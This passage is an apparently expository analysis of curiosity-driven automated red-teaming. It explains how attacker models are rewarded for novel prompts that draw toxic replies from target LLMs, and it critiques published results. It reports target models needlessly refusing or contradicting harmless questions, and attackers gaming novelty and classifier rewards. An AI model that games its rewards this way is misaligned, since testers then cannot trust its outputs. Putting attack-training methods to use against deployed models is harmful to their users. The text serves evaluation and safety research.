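One response is to adjust the bonus during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which calls fixed weights "notoriously brittle", tested a version that switches the bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target. It worked, but the target needed careful tuning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also adjusts the weight automatically, and computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens, which reduces the bonus the model can earn by spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. Either change might make an entropy bonus safer to use when training an attacker, but the bonus still wouldn't depend on what the attacker has already written.

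### Is memory what makes the difference?

Hong and colleagues conclude that methods with a memory of past test cases increase coverage more than methods without one. In their experiments, the novelty bonuses clearly did better than the three kinds of added randomness, at least in diversity, but it is less clear whether memory is the reason.

Unlike an entropy bonus, the novelty bonuses use a history of earlier texts and measure how similar two texts are. A fair test of the history's effect would compare two bonuses based on the same similarity measure, one using the whole history and the other only the current batch. Hong and colleagues based their closest baseline on the method of Casper and colleagues, but they describe it as rewarding varied responses from the target, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the history's effect either. The scoring also favored the novelty-trained attacker,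 because the two diversity measures closely resembled the bonuses it was trained on.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, came closer to a fair test, though with mathematics problems instead of attacks. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and added bonuses based on the final answer. One was the 1/√n bonus from curiosity research, where n is the number of times the model had already given that answer to that question. They subtracted a constant from this bonus so that very common answers incurred a penalty. The other used no history and penalized an answer for each copy of it in the current batch.

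During training, models given the bonus with a history solved more questions and tried more distinct answers overall. The batch penalty produced more variety within a batch. In batches of eight answers to questions they had not yet solved, models gave an average of 5.39 distinct answers with the batch penalty, 4.86 with the history bonus and 4.81 with neither. At the end of training, models trained with the batch penalty were also more likely to get at least one answer right when allowed many attempts.

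Song, Kempe and Munos explain the split with two extreme cases. A model with a history bonus could fill a batch with copies of whichever answer it had given least often, exploring a lot over time but showing no variety within any one batch. A model with a batch penalty could give the same eight distinct answers in every round. In practice, the two approaches seemed to complement each other.

Hong and colleagues scored each method on all the test cases it wrote during training, which is where a novelty bonus based on past test cases should help most. That is the right measure for a tester who keeps everything the attacker writes. But a tester who wants to reuse the trained attacker on later models needs variety in its final output, which the bonus doesn't guarantee.

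GX-Chen and colleagues increased variety without a memory by changing the reward. Every output above a quality threshold gets a bonus that offsets its rarity under the reference model, so the optimal policy gives all these outputs equal probability. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many of the models trained this way gave both answers about equally often. On open-ended chat requests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the better of two versions of the method gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.96 under GRPO, although the diversity of its embeddings was no higher. For an attacker, this method would have the same weakness as an entropy bonus. It equalizes the probabilities of individual strings, so a tactic with 1,000 effective phrasings would still get 100 times the probability of a tactic with ten.

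## Measuring novelty by wording and by meaning

A bonus must compare texts with one another to treat 1,000 phrasings of one attack as repetition. Two questions are often similar in wording but not in meaning, or the reverse, so Hong and colleagues use one bonus for novel wording and another for novel meaning.

Three harmless questions show how the bonuses differ. Suppose the history contains a single test case, "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The attacker might write "If you were famous, what would you do?", which changes the subject by changing one word. Or it might write "Suppose nobody could see you. How would you spend the day?", which asks nearly the same thing in different words.

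### Counting shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Leaving out punctuation, the original question has eight words and therefore seven 2-grams, or word pairs, from "if you" to "you do". The question about fame also has seven pairs, and five of them occur in the original. The other two contain the word "famous". The paraphrase has ten pairs, of which only "would you" occurs in the original. Longer runs show the same contrast:

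| Length of run | Question about fame: runs shared with the original | Paraphrase: runs shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 of 8 | 3 of 11 |
| 2 words | 5 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 words | 3 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| 4 words | 1 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 words | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |

BLEU turns counts like these into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers introduced it in 2002 to judge machine translations by their overlap with human translations, called references. For each length n, it computes the share of the new text's n-grams that also occur in the references. An n-gram that appears several times in the new text counts only as often as it appears in a single reference, so repeating a common word doesn't raise the score. BLEU-k is the geometric mean of the shares for lengths 1 to k, which is the kth root of their product. BLEU also penalizes texts shorter than the references, but neither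 new question is shorter than the original.

For the question about fame, BLEU-2 is √(7/8 × 5/7), or 0.79. BLEU-3 is 0.68 and BLEU-4 is 0.50. BLEU-5 is zero because the two questions share no run of five words, and a single zero makes the product zero. For the paraphrase, BLEU-2 is √(3/11 × 1/10), or 0.17, and BLEU-3 through BLEU-5 are zero. Many programs replace the zeros with small positive numbers, so exact scores vary.

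SelfBLEU applies the same calculation to a set of generated texts, with no human references. Each text's score is its BLEU against all the others, and a high average means that the set is repetitive. Hong and colleagues turn this into a bonus by scoring each new test case x against the history and reversing the sign:

B_word(x) = −(BLEU-2 + BLEU-3 + BLEU-4 + BLEU-5) / 4

The formula is printed as a sum but described as an average. The division by four and the choice of lengths follow *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reran the method with the same settings before proposing changes to it. An exact copy of the original would get −1. The question about fame gets −0.49 and the paraphrase gets −0.04, so by this measure the paraphrase is almost entirely new.

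The new test case has to be scored before it is added to the history. Otherwise, it would match itself perfectly, and every test case would score −1.

An attacker can also raise this bonus with a small change. In the question about fame, changing one word in eight raised it from −1 to −0.49, about half the available range. A new word disrupts long runs more than short ones. In the middle of a ten-word question, it removes only two of the nine word pairs but five of the six five-word runs. An attacker could keep the frame "If you were ..., what would you do?" and insert a different word each time, and the bonus would stay at −0.49 until the attacker ran out of unused words.

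With a longer history, a run counts as shared if any earlier test case contains it. Suppose the attacker had also written "How would you spend the day at the beach?" and "Suppose nobody could see the moon." The paraphrase would then share eight of its ten word pairs with the history, although no single earlier text contains more than five of them. Common phrases therefore stop earning a bonus quite early, and the attacker has to find unusual combinations of words. It can do this by inventing words. In several of the samples Zhao and colleagues printed, the attacker trained with the original bonuses joined words with hyphens or with no space. A new compound can't match anything in the history, so the wording bonus may have encouraged this.

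### Comparing meanings

The second bonus uses sentence embeddings. Developers train an embedding model on pairs of related texts so that related texts get vectors, or lists of numbers, that point in similar directions. Zhao et al. and Zheng et al. both used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that returns 384 numbers for each text.

The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖‖v‖)

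The dot product u·v multiplies the first number in u by the first in v, the second by the second, and so on, and adds up the results. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u·u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The bonus is the negative of the average similarity to the N test cases in the history:

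B_mean(x) = −(1/N)·Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here φ is the embedding model, and the sum runs over every earlier test case x′.

Invented vectors of three numbers are enough to illustrate the example. The first number stands for being unseen, the second for what a person would do, and the third for fame. The original question is (4, 3, 0), the paraphrase is (3, 4, 0) and the question about fame is (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The paraphrase has a dot product of 24 with the original, so the cosine is 24/25 and the bonus is −0.96. The question about fame has a dot product of 9 with the original, so its bonus is −0.36. The question about fame therefore gets the higher bonus, which reverses the ranking by wording.

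The two bonuses sum to −0.85 for the question about fame and −1.00 for the paraphrase. These totals are close because each question repeats the original in one respect. A question about the height of a mountain in Peru would score close to zero on both measures, so its total would be much higher.

The numbers in a real embedding don't have tidy labels, and a real model might place the question about fame quite close to the original, since both are hypothetical questions with nearly the same words. There are also cases in which the embedding bonus is likely to misjudge novelty altogether:

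- "Which plants do well in shade?" and "Which plants do badly in shade?" ask for opposite things, but embedding models tend to give such pairs similar vectors. If a target answered one correctly and the other wrongly, the second test case would earn little for finding a new failure.
- If the attacker adds a question about Portuguese rivers to the end of an old test case, the vector moves although the original question is still there, word for word. The attacker earns a bonus for the padding.
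- A translation into Portuguese shares hardly any word sequences with the original, and a model trained mostly on English may place it far away. Both bonuses would then treat it as new. That may suit a tester who wants to check other languages, but the question itself hasn't changed.

Embeddings also tend to track the topic of an attack more closely than its tactic.

Averaging causes a further problem, however good the embeddings are. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine equals the dot product of φ(x) with the average of the history's vectors, so the bonus depends on the history only through that average. Suppose half the test cases in the history are about gardening, all with the vector (1, 0, 0), and the other half are about chess, all with (0, 1, 0). The average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). An exact copy of an old chess question gets −0.5, while a new question about gardeners who play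 chess, halfway between the two at (0.71, 0.71, 0), gets −0.71. This measure therefore penalizes the attacker more for combining two old topics than for copying an old question. The wording bonus helps here because it gives the copy −1.

### The full objective

Hong and colleagues add both novelty bonuses and the entropy bonus to the basic objective. In the notation used so far, the attacker maximizes

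E[R(y) + λ_W·B_word(x) + λ_M·B_mean(x) − λ_E·log π(x|z)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The weights λ_W and λ_M are both 1.0, λ_E is 0.01 and β is 0.001. Only R(y) depends on the target's response. The other terms are computed from the test case, the history, and the attacker's and reference model's probabilities.

The next table shows the reward calculation for two test cases with invented values. The fresh one has a probability of e⁻³⁰ under the attacker and e⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model. The familiar one, which the attacker writes often, has probabilities of e⁻⁵ and e⁻²⁵, respectively.

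| Term | Fresh test case | Familiar test case |
|---|---|---|
| Success score | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wording bonus | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| Embedding bonus | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| KL penalty | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.59 | −0.47 |

The familiar test case is slightly more successful, but its total reward is more than a point lower. Without the novelty and entropy terms, it would have had the higher reward, and training would have favored it.

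Like the entropy bonus, the novelty bonuses can reward nonsense, because a string of random characters shares no word sequences with earlier test cases and its embedding may be far from theirs. In tasks where the attacker writes instructions, Hong and colleagues therefore use a public classifier to estimate the probability that a test case is gibberish, and subtract that probability from the reward. They also applied this penalty to the methods they compared against, and report that every method learned to keep it at 0.1 or less. The movie-review experiment had no gibberish penalty, so only the weak KL penalty discouraged nonsense there.

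The attacker writes one token at a time, but in the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, it receives the embedding bonus only after the last token, because novelty is scored on the complete text. PPO then has to assign credit to the earlier tokens. They also tested a bonus given at every token, which is larger when the text so far is rare both in the history and in the current attacker's output. The two bonuses performed about equally well, so the delay does not seem to have been a serious problem for test cases of about ten tokens.

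### How the embedding bonus must have been scaled

Hong and colleagues printed a slightly different formula for B_mean from the one above. Theirs has no 1/N, so it sums the similarities instead of averaging them, and it divides by the squares of the vectors' lengths. Taken literally, neither choice fits the rest of their paper. In an appendix, they report that a weight of 1.0 worked best for both novelty bonuses, probably because both are "bounded between [0,1]", like the success score.

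The squares in the printed formula are most likely a typesetting slip. The standard symbol for ordinary length, ‖v‖₂, has a small 2 below the line, but the printed formula has the 2 above it. Zhao and colleagues print it below. Identical texts should always score 1, but with squared lengths, the similarity of a text to an exact copy would be 1 divided by the square of its vector's length. That is 0.25 for a vector of length 2 and 4 for a vector of length 0.5. If the embedding model returns vectors of length 1, as many do, the two versions give the same result.

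The missing 1/N matters far more. With the 100,000 test cases of the movie review task and an average similarity of 0.2, the sum for a test case near the end of training would be about 20,000, while the reward for success is at most 1. The target's response would have had almost no effect on the attacker's total reward.

The published training settings are also evidence against a plain sum. They turn off automatic rescaling of rewards and cap the size of a reward at 10. At an average similarity of 0.2, the sum passes 10 once the history holds more than 50 test cases, and the first round alone produced 128. From then on, nearly every test case would have received the same reward of −10, whether it succeeded or not. Since the attackers clearly learned to succeed, the calculation must have included an average or something close to it.

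Zhao and colleagues define the original bonus as an average over the history. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because they make a similar slip in one of their diversity measures, where they divide a sum over pairs of texts by the number of texts instead of the number of pairs. Zheng and colleagues print a sum, but over test cases sampled from the history. If the sample has a fixed size, the sum can't keep growing, and using a smaller weight gives the same result as averaging.

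If the similarities are between 0 and 1, averaging their negatives still gives a value between −1 and 0, which is outside the stated range of 0 to 1. Adding 1 would move the average into that range without changing which attacker is best, because every test case would gain the same amount.

At any given moment, the sum and the average of the similarities rank test cases in the same order, but they penalize repetition differently. With a sum, each additional copy of a test case lowers the bonus for the next copy by 1, however long the history is. If similarities are between 0 and 1, one more copy in a history of 50,000 lowers an average-based bonus by at most 0.00002.

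### A reward that changes during training

Repeating a test case lowers its novelty bonuses but not its success score, so its total reward changes during training. Suppose the history contains 100 test cases that have no words in common with a new one and whose vectors are all perpendicular to its vector. If the attacker then writes nothing but copies of the new test case, the bonuses for the next copy change as follows:

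| Copies already in the history | Wording bonus | Embedding bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.09 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.50 |

The wording bonus falls to its minimum after one copy and stays there, so it is the same for a second copy as for a thousandth. The embedding bonus depends on the copies' share of the history, so it falls gradually and can recover. If the attacker writes 800 unrelated test cases after those 100 copies, the copies make up only a tenth of the history, and the embedding bonus for another copy is back to −0.10, while the wording bonus is still −1.

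Standard reinforcement learning theory and the earlier formula for the best attacker both assume that the reward for an action in a given situation doesn't depend on when the agent takes it. The formula still holds with the two bonuses included in R(x) if the history is fixed, but each new batch changes the history and therefore the best attacker. A gap of 0.1 in novelty still changes the odds by a factor of thousands, so the best attacker at any one moment may be almost as narrow as before, but it concentrates on different test cases as the history grows. An attacker that always matched this changing optimum would produce a wide range of test cases over all of training but a very narrow range in any one batch, much like the extreme case that Song, Kempe and Munos described for mathematics problems.

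In practice, attackers can't follow the changing novelty bonus so closely, because PPO limits how far each update can go. PPO's value model also takes time to adjust, but this delay probably helps by discouraging the attacker from repeating test cases that already work. Suppose a familiar test case used to earn 0.9 in total and now earns 0.8 because the history contains more texts like it. If the value model still predicts 0.9, the advantage is −0.1, and PPO makes the test case less likely even though it still succeeds.

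A drop in the bonus across all test cases is less useful. As common phrases accumulate in the history, the wording bonus tends to fall for everything the attacker writes. Until the value model adjusts, most advantages are too low, and PPO discourages good test cases along with poor ones. Many implementations correct for this by subtracting the batch's average advantage.

A uniform decline does not affect GRPO's comparisons within a group, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in novelty. Suppose all eight test cases in a group succeed and score 1, and seven have a total novelty bonus of −0.30 while the eighth has −0.28. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it alone had succeeded.

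The changing reward also disturbs training less as the history grows. In the movie review task, the attacker wrote about 100 test cases per round. Adding 100 to a history of 100 can substantially change the average similarity for a given test case, while adding 100 to a history of 50,000 changes it by no more than about 0.002. PPO uses each batch for only a few passes before collecting a new one, so late in training the reward is almost constant from one update to the next. This makes learning steadier, but new test cases then have little effect on the embedding bonus. Zhao and colleagues argue that this lets the attacker repeat itself again.

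A tester also can't judge progress by the total reward, which may fall while the attacker is finding more failures. Novelty bonuses recorded at different times aren't comparable either, since a test case written in the first round has almost no earlier ones to resemble. Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier work for using these recorded values to measure diversity. After training ends, they compare every test case with the complete history and give higher scores to those with few close neighbors. Their criticism doesn't apply to the main diversity results of Hong and colleagues, who drew random subsets of 100 successful test cases and measured how much those in each subset differed.

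## The first curiosity-driven attackers and their results

Hong and colleagues presented their novelty bonuses at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Their attacker became a standard baseline, and the 2026 paper *Stable-GFlowNet* still uses it for comparison. The GPT-2 attacker was small even then, and most targets had little or no safety training, so the experiments tell us about the rewards but not about how current models behave.

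### Three targets and four baselines

In the movie review task, the target was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on reviews. The attacker received the first four words of a review and could add at most ten tokens. In the other two tasks, the attacker received a numbered list of three instructions, picked at random from a public dataset, and wrote the fourth in up to 20 tokens. The target in one of these tasks was GPT2-alpaca, a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. The target in the other was Dolly-v2-7B, a larger instruction-following model from Databricks.

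Hong and colleagues compared their novelty-trained attacker, which also received the entropy bonus, with four baselines:

- The ordinary attacker trained on the success score and the KL penalty.
- The response-diversity attacker also earned a reward for drawing varied responses from the target, which is how Hong and colleagues describe the method of Casper and colleagues.
- The zero-shot baseline was GPT-2 with no red-team training and an added request to provoke a toxic or rude reply.
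- The few-shot baseline also saw example test cases from the zero-shot baseline, mostly ones that had drawn more toxic replies.

The three trained attackers started from the same GPT-2 model and used PPO. Each method had three runs with different random seeds. Each run produced about 100,000 test cases in the movie review task and 40,000 in each instruction task.

The failure classifier, a hate speech detector built on the language model RoBERTa, estimated the probability that a response was toxic. Hong and colleagues used a range of probability thresholds for success. For each threshold, they plotted the share of test cases whose responses scored above it and the diversity of those test cases.

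### More variety, and sometimes more success

In the movie review task, the novelty-trained attacker succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers, and its successful test cases were much more diverse in wording and meaning. In the instruction tasks, it also succeeded more often than they did. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues tested two stronger targets, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. They used more test cases for these targets because every method needed more attempts to find failures.

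| Target | Test cases | Success of the novelty-trained attacker | Its diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (movie reviews) | 100,000 | Similar to the other trained attackers | Highest |
| GPT2-alpaca | 40,000 | Highest | Highest overall |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 40,000 | Highest | Highest |
| Vicuna-7B | 120,000 | Comparable, but below the response-diversity attacker | Highest |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 120,000 | Comparable, but below the response-diversity attacker | Highest |

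In the diversity comparison against GPT2-alpaca, the ordinary attacker's test cases were also quite varied in meaning, but few of them drew responses that the classifier rated as clearly toxic. An attacker that has learned little still writes much like its reference model, so its output can be diverse without being useful.

In the printed samples from the Dolly experiment, eight of the ordinary attacker's nine examples are versions of one question, and the same is true of the response-diversity attacker. The novelty-trained attacker's nine examples are all different, but at least five are about sex, so the topics vary less than the wording. Hong and colleagues also noticed that this attacker sometimes wrote unfinished sentences, which Dolly tended to complete instead of treating them as instructions.

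### Exploration and the first success

Hong and colleagues had not expected the novelty bonus to raise the success rate. They hypothesize that successful test cases are harder to find in the instruction tasks, so an attacker that explores more is more likely to find them. Under the reward formula, novelty bonuses differ between test cases even when every test case fails, which could keep the attacker exploring until one succeeds.

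The appendix on GPT-3.5 contains some support for this. Hong and colleagues reported the ordinary attacker's four runs separately. Two runs found successful test cases and then lost their variety, while the other two stayed varied but found few test cases that worked. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for an attacker that depends on luck for its first success.

Other results fit less well. If exploration matters most when failures are rare, the novelty-trained attacker's advantage in success should have been largest against Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but it disappeared there. The paper's text also describes the response-diversity attacker as having "similar quality" to the novelty-trained one in the instruction tasks, while its chart captions describe the novelty-trained attacker as better than all the baselines. If the text is right, an attacker without a history of past test cases got most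 of the same benefit.

Zhao and colleagues reran both methods against GPT2-alpaca with three seeds and found that the novelty-trained attacker had no advantage in success rate. It succeeded 86.8% of the time, and the ordinary attacker, which evidently had no trouble finding failures, succeeded 88.5% of the time. The claim that novelty bonuses preserve success therefore has better support than the claim that they increase it. Hong and colleagues did not report how many attempts each attacker needed before its first success, which would test the hypothesis directly.

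The success rates are also hard to interpret because they cover every test case from the whole training run, which mixes how quickly an attacker learns with how good it becomes. Suppose two attackers both end up succeeding 90% of the time, but one reaches that level after a tenth of the run and the other after half, and neither succeeds before then. Their overall rates would be 81% and 45%. The rule for ending training adds to this effect, because every method got only as many rounds as the fastest one needed to average a reward above 0.9 for ten rounds in a row. Slower learners therefore had little time to catch up.

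*Stable-GFlowNet* avoids the problem by testing only finished attackers. It also averages the toxicity of five responses to each test case, which reduces the influence of chance, since a target may give a harmless response to a prompt one time and a toxic one the next.

Three runs per method is also a small sample. Hong and colleagues drew 95% confidence intervals around their curves, but intervals from three runs can easily miss rare outcomes. Against GPT-3.5, the ordinary attacker's four runs found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct test cases that scored above 0.9. From the first three alone, nobody would have expected a result like the fourth. Tava recommends reporting individual runs for samples this small, as Hong and colleagues did here.

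### Scoring an attacker with its own reward

The diversity results have a different weakness. Hong and colleagues rewarded their attacker for low SelfBLEU and low cosine similarity between embeddings, then used the same two measures to compare it with attackers that received no such reward. An attacker can improve both scores with invented words or irrelevant padding, so good scores don't show that the test cases became more varied in ways a tester would care about.

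The same problem arises whenever a method and its evaluation share a definition of variety. In *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, the attacker builds attacks from a taxonomy, and the coverage score counts categories in that taxonomy. The paper therefore includes a "circularity check" based on embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. The researchers first replaced each attack's goal and any names in it with placeholders, so that the comparison would reflect how the attack worked rather than its goal. With one embedding model, a rival attacker came first, ahead of *AutoPI*'s own versions.

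Several of Hong and colleagues' results can serve as a check on whether the bonuses merely optimized the diversity scores, though none was designed for this purpose. The first comes from their ablation, which added the bonuses separately and in combination, but only on the movie review task. Each novelty bonus increased diversity, though not as much as both did together with the entropy bonus. The wording bonus improved diversity of meaning as well as wording, although it did not directly reward distance between embeddings. The gain in diversity of meaning therefore can't simply come from optimizing the score. This evidence is still limited, since changing the words of a test case usually moves its embedding at least a little.

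The novelty-trained attacker also drew more varied responses from Dolly than any baseline did, including the attacker that Hong and colleagues had rewarded for varied responses. They suggest that the response-diversity reward fell short because it ignored earlier batches. Some of the gain is automatic, since a target will usually give different answers to different questions. But the gain would probably have been smaller if the attacker had only padded its prompts or slightly reworded them.

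The largest difference is in the number of distinct successes. Against Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the novelty-trained attacker wrote about 50,000 different test cases that scored above 0.9. Hong and colleagues put the baselines at around 500, although the ordinary attacker reached 8,395 in one run. The count treats two test cases as different if a single character differs, so 50,000 distinct strings could contain far fewer distinct attacks. It does show that the baselines very often repeated their test cases word for word.

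The rerun by Zhao and colleagues provides independent evidence, including a measure that neither attacker had as a reward:

| Measure, against GPT2-alpaca | Ordinary attacker | Novelty-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Diversity of wording (SelfBLEU) | 0.037 | 0.570 |
| Diversity of meaning (embedding distance) | 0.031 | 0.360 |
| Vendi score based on embeddings | 0.010 | 0.076 |

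The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set. In its basic form, it is 1 if all the items are identical and equals the size of the set if they are completely dissimilar. Zhao and colleagues report it on a smaller scale, but the ratio is still informative, and the novelty-trained attacker's score was more than seven times as high. This version uses cosine similarities between embeddings, so it is not fully independent of the reward. An attacker that produces similar text with dissimilar embeddings will raise both.

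### Spread and coverage

Even a diversity measure that no attacker had trained on might not measure coverage. Hong and colleagues sensibly measured diversity within subsets of 100 test cases, because SelfBLEU tends to rise as a set grows and each text has more possible matches. But this measures only how far apart typical test cases are.

Suppose one attacker finds only two kinds of failure and writes equal numbers of test cases for each. The two kinds are unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0, and test cases of the same kind have identical embeddings. Half of all pairs are then at distance 0 and half at distance 1, for an average of 0.5. Another attacker finds 20 kinds, also in equal numbers, but any two kinds have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Then 95% of pairs are at distance 0.4 and the average is 0.38, so the attacker with two kinds gets the higher diversity score. Their Vendi scores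 would be in the right order, at 2 and about 6, but the second attacker's score would still be less than a third of the number of kinds it found.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes a related objection, that varied embeddings don't necessarily mean varied attack styles or risk categories. Hong and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method achieves greater coverage. Their experiments show greater spread and many more distinct strings, which makes greater coverage a reasonable guess. But they couldn't measure coverage because they did not sort the successful attacks by kind of failure.

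### The 196 successes against LLaMA2

The most widely reported result came from attacking LLaMA2-7b-chat, a chatbot that Meta had fine-tuned with human preferences to avoid harmful replies. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that the model gave toxic responses to 0.00% of the prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Hong and colleagues trained their attacker against it with the same setup as in the instruction tasks and found 196 test cases whose responses a classifier rated as toxic.

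Hong and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which sixteen people, including the authors and colleagues, each spent five minutes trying to draw toxic replies from the same model. The participants wrote 100 test cases, and none of the responses scored above 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign of the strength of automated red-teaming, and MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced in an article that the technique "outperformed human testers".

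The pilot is too small to support that. If the attacker wrote 40,000 test cases, as in the other instruction tasks, its 196 successes are a rate of about 0.5%. People with the same success rate would have had a 61% chance of finding none in 100 attempts. Zero successes in 100 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, six times the attacker's.

Meta's experience suggests the same. In its last reported round of testing on the 7-billion-parameter model, experienced red-teamers found an average of 0.45 prompts per person per hour that led the model to violate Meta's safety rules. At that rate, sixteen people working for five minutes each, or 80 minutes in total, would find 0.6 such prompts. The rules covered much more than toxic language, so the expected number of toxic replies would be lower still.

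The attacker's one real advantage over the participants was that it could easily make tens of thousands of attempts. That advantage is a good reason to automate testing, but it doesn't depend on curiosity. Hong and colleagues reported no result for the ordinary attacker against LLaMA2, so the experiment doesn't show whether the novelty bonuses were necessary.

### Polite corrections with high toxicity scores

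A larger problem is that in 13 of the 14 different successes the paper prints, LLaMA2 politely objects to the question. When asked to describe a time playing college football, it replied that college football is not a real or safe activity, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%. When asked what a child can do for a parent, it answered that children cannot provide any support, which scored 85%. A reply that a language model can't become a doctor scored 94%. The highest score, 99%, went to a statement that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient.

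Many of these replies are false or absurd, but few readers would call them toxic. The closest to a real insult is a reply that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences, which scored 88% but was part of a clumsy explanation of why the question makes no sense.

LLaMA2's answers seem to come from the instructions that Hong and colleagues, following Meta's practice, placed before each test case. These told the model to explain why a question made no sense instead of giving an incorrect answer. The attacker was a very small model that often wrote odd questions, and LLaMA2 seems to have applied the instruction to ordinary questions as well.

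The classifier's training data offers a plausible but untested reason why these explanations scored so high. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write about 274,000 short statements on 13 minority groups, half of them toxic. Over 98% contained no profanity or slurs, because the purpose was to teach classifiers to recognize implied hate. A classifier trained on such data has to respond to claims about what a group of people is like. "Children are not capable of" has the form of a demeaning generalization, as does the same phrase about cats.

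The ToxiGen classifier was still a defensible choice. Meta had used it to evaluate LLaMA2, so the results were comparable, and it had performed well on the kind of text it was made for. *ROBBIE* (2023) cites an AUC of 93% on ToxiGen's validation data, meaning that a random toxic statement outscores a random harmless one 93% of the time. But ToxiGen's statements average fewer than 90 characters and are not chatbot apologies. An attacker's attempts also aren't a random sample. Its reward comes from the classifier's score, so training directs it toward any harmless response that the classifier scores highly. Over 40,000 attempts, a false alarm on one response in 200 would be enough to produce all 196 successes.

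In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found similar errors in the hate speech classifier that Hong and colleagues had used in their main experiments. In four examples, the classifier rated LLaMA2's plain refusals of harmful requests between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated them 0.02 or less. Lee and colleagues report that these errors also misled the novelty-trained attacker, which had no successes against LLaMA2 in their own test with Llama Guard.

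Hong and colleagues argued that finding any toxic responses at all showed the potential of their method. None of the printed examples is clearly toxic, though the successes they didn't print may include some that are. The attacker did find another kind of failure, in which LLaMA2 told users that dogs can't have offspring and that cats and dogs can't live in the same house. A developer would want to know that the model's safety instructions were making it deny obvious facts, but a toxicity classifier mislabels such replies.

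These errors may not carry over to the main experiments. GPT2-alpaca and Dolly had no comparable safety training, so they were less likely to refuse or correct the user, and many of the printed responses from Dolly are plainly offensive. Hong and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores for Dolly's responses with those of two other toxicity classifiers and found correlations of 0.95 and 0.92. However, one of the two was the ToxiGen classifier, and classifiers that make similar mistakes will have correlated scores.

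They then asked GPT-4 to label 3,000 responses for each method. It agreed with the classifier about 76% of the time, but the paper's figures leave it unclear how many of the successes that the classifier counted against Dolly were real. As printed, the table of agreements implies that GPT-4 confirmed only 53% of the classifier's toxic verdicts. If the table's axis labels were swapped by mistake, the share is 87%, and the classifier missed nearly half of the responses that GPT-4 labeled toxic. The precision and recall printed beside the table, 0.71 and 0.94, match this second reading, but only if they describe the harmless responses instead of the toxic ones.

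## Long histories and the balance between novelty and success

Even with a perfect failure classifier, adding a novelty bonus to the success score would leave two problems. The embedding bonus becomes less sensitive to repetition as the history grows. Someone also has to decide in advance how heavily to weight novelty against success, although the right balance differs between targets. Zhao and colleagues designed DiveR-CT to address both problems.

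### Why the average stops responding

For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between a new test case x and the N test cases in the history is φ(x)·m, where φ(x) is the embedding of x and m is the mean of the stored embeddings. If the attacker writes x twice in a row, the average similarity rises from s the first time to (N·s + 1)/(N + 1) the second, an increase of (1 − s)/(N + 1). Since s can't be lower than −1, the increase is at most 2/(N + 1). After 10,000 test cases, one more duplicate lowers the bonus by at most about 0.0002, and by less than 0.0001 in the usual case where s is positive. A gain of 0.01 in the success score would make up for at least 50 duplicates.

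Zhao and colleagues derive the same limit for near-copies. Each of their main runs produced 512,000 test cases in batches of 256. If, by the end of such a run, an attacker filled a batch with copies of a test case unrelated to the rest of the history, the bonus for the next copy would fall by only 0.0005.

Outliers are therefore the main danger. Once the attacker finds a test case far from everything else in the history, it can repeatedly write nearly the same thing for almost the full bonus. The formula also has only one best direction at any moment, because −φ(x)·m is highest when φ(x) points directly away from m. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the attacker trained with the original bonuses had moved mostly in one direction, while DiveR-CT had spread out more evenly. The plot only illustrates the problem, because two dimensions leave out most of what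 an embedding contains.

### Comparing with the nearest neighbors

DiveR-CT averages over only the k earlier test cases most similar to the new one:

B_near(x) = −(1/k)·Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

where the sum runs over those k neighbors. Zhao and colleagues set k to 16. The next table compares the bonuses for an invented case. The history holds 10,000 test cases whose average similarity to the new one is 0.1, and its 16 nearest neighbors each have a similarity of 0.4.

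| Copies already in the history | Average over the whole history | Average over the 16 nearest | Nearest one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1000 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | −0.1001 | −0.44 | −1 |
| 8 | −0.1007 | −0.70 | −1 |
| 16 | −0.1014 | −1 | −1 |
| 1,000 | −0.1818 | −1 | −1 |

If the bonus uses only the nearest neighbor, a single repeat brings the full penalty. If it uses 16 neighbors, the first copy lowers the bonus by about 0.04, which is still about 400 times the reduction under the average, and 16 copies bring the bonus to its minimum however long the history is.

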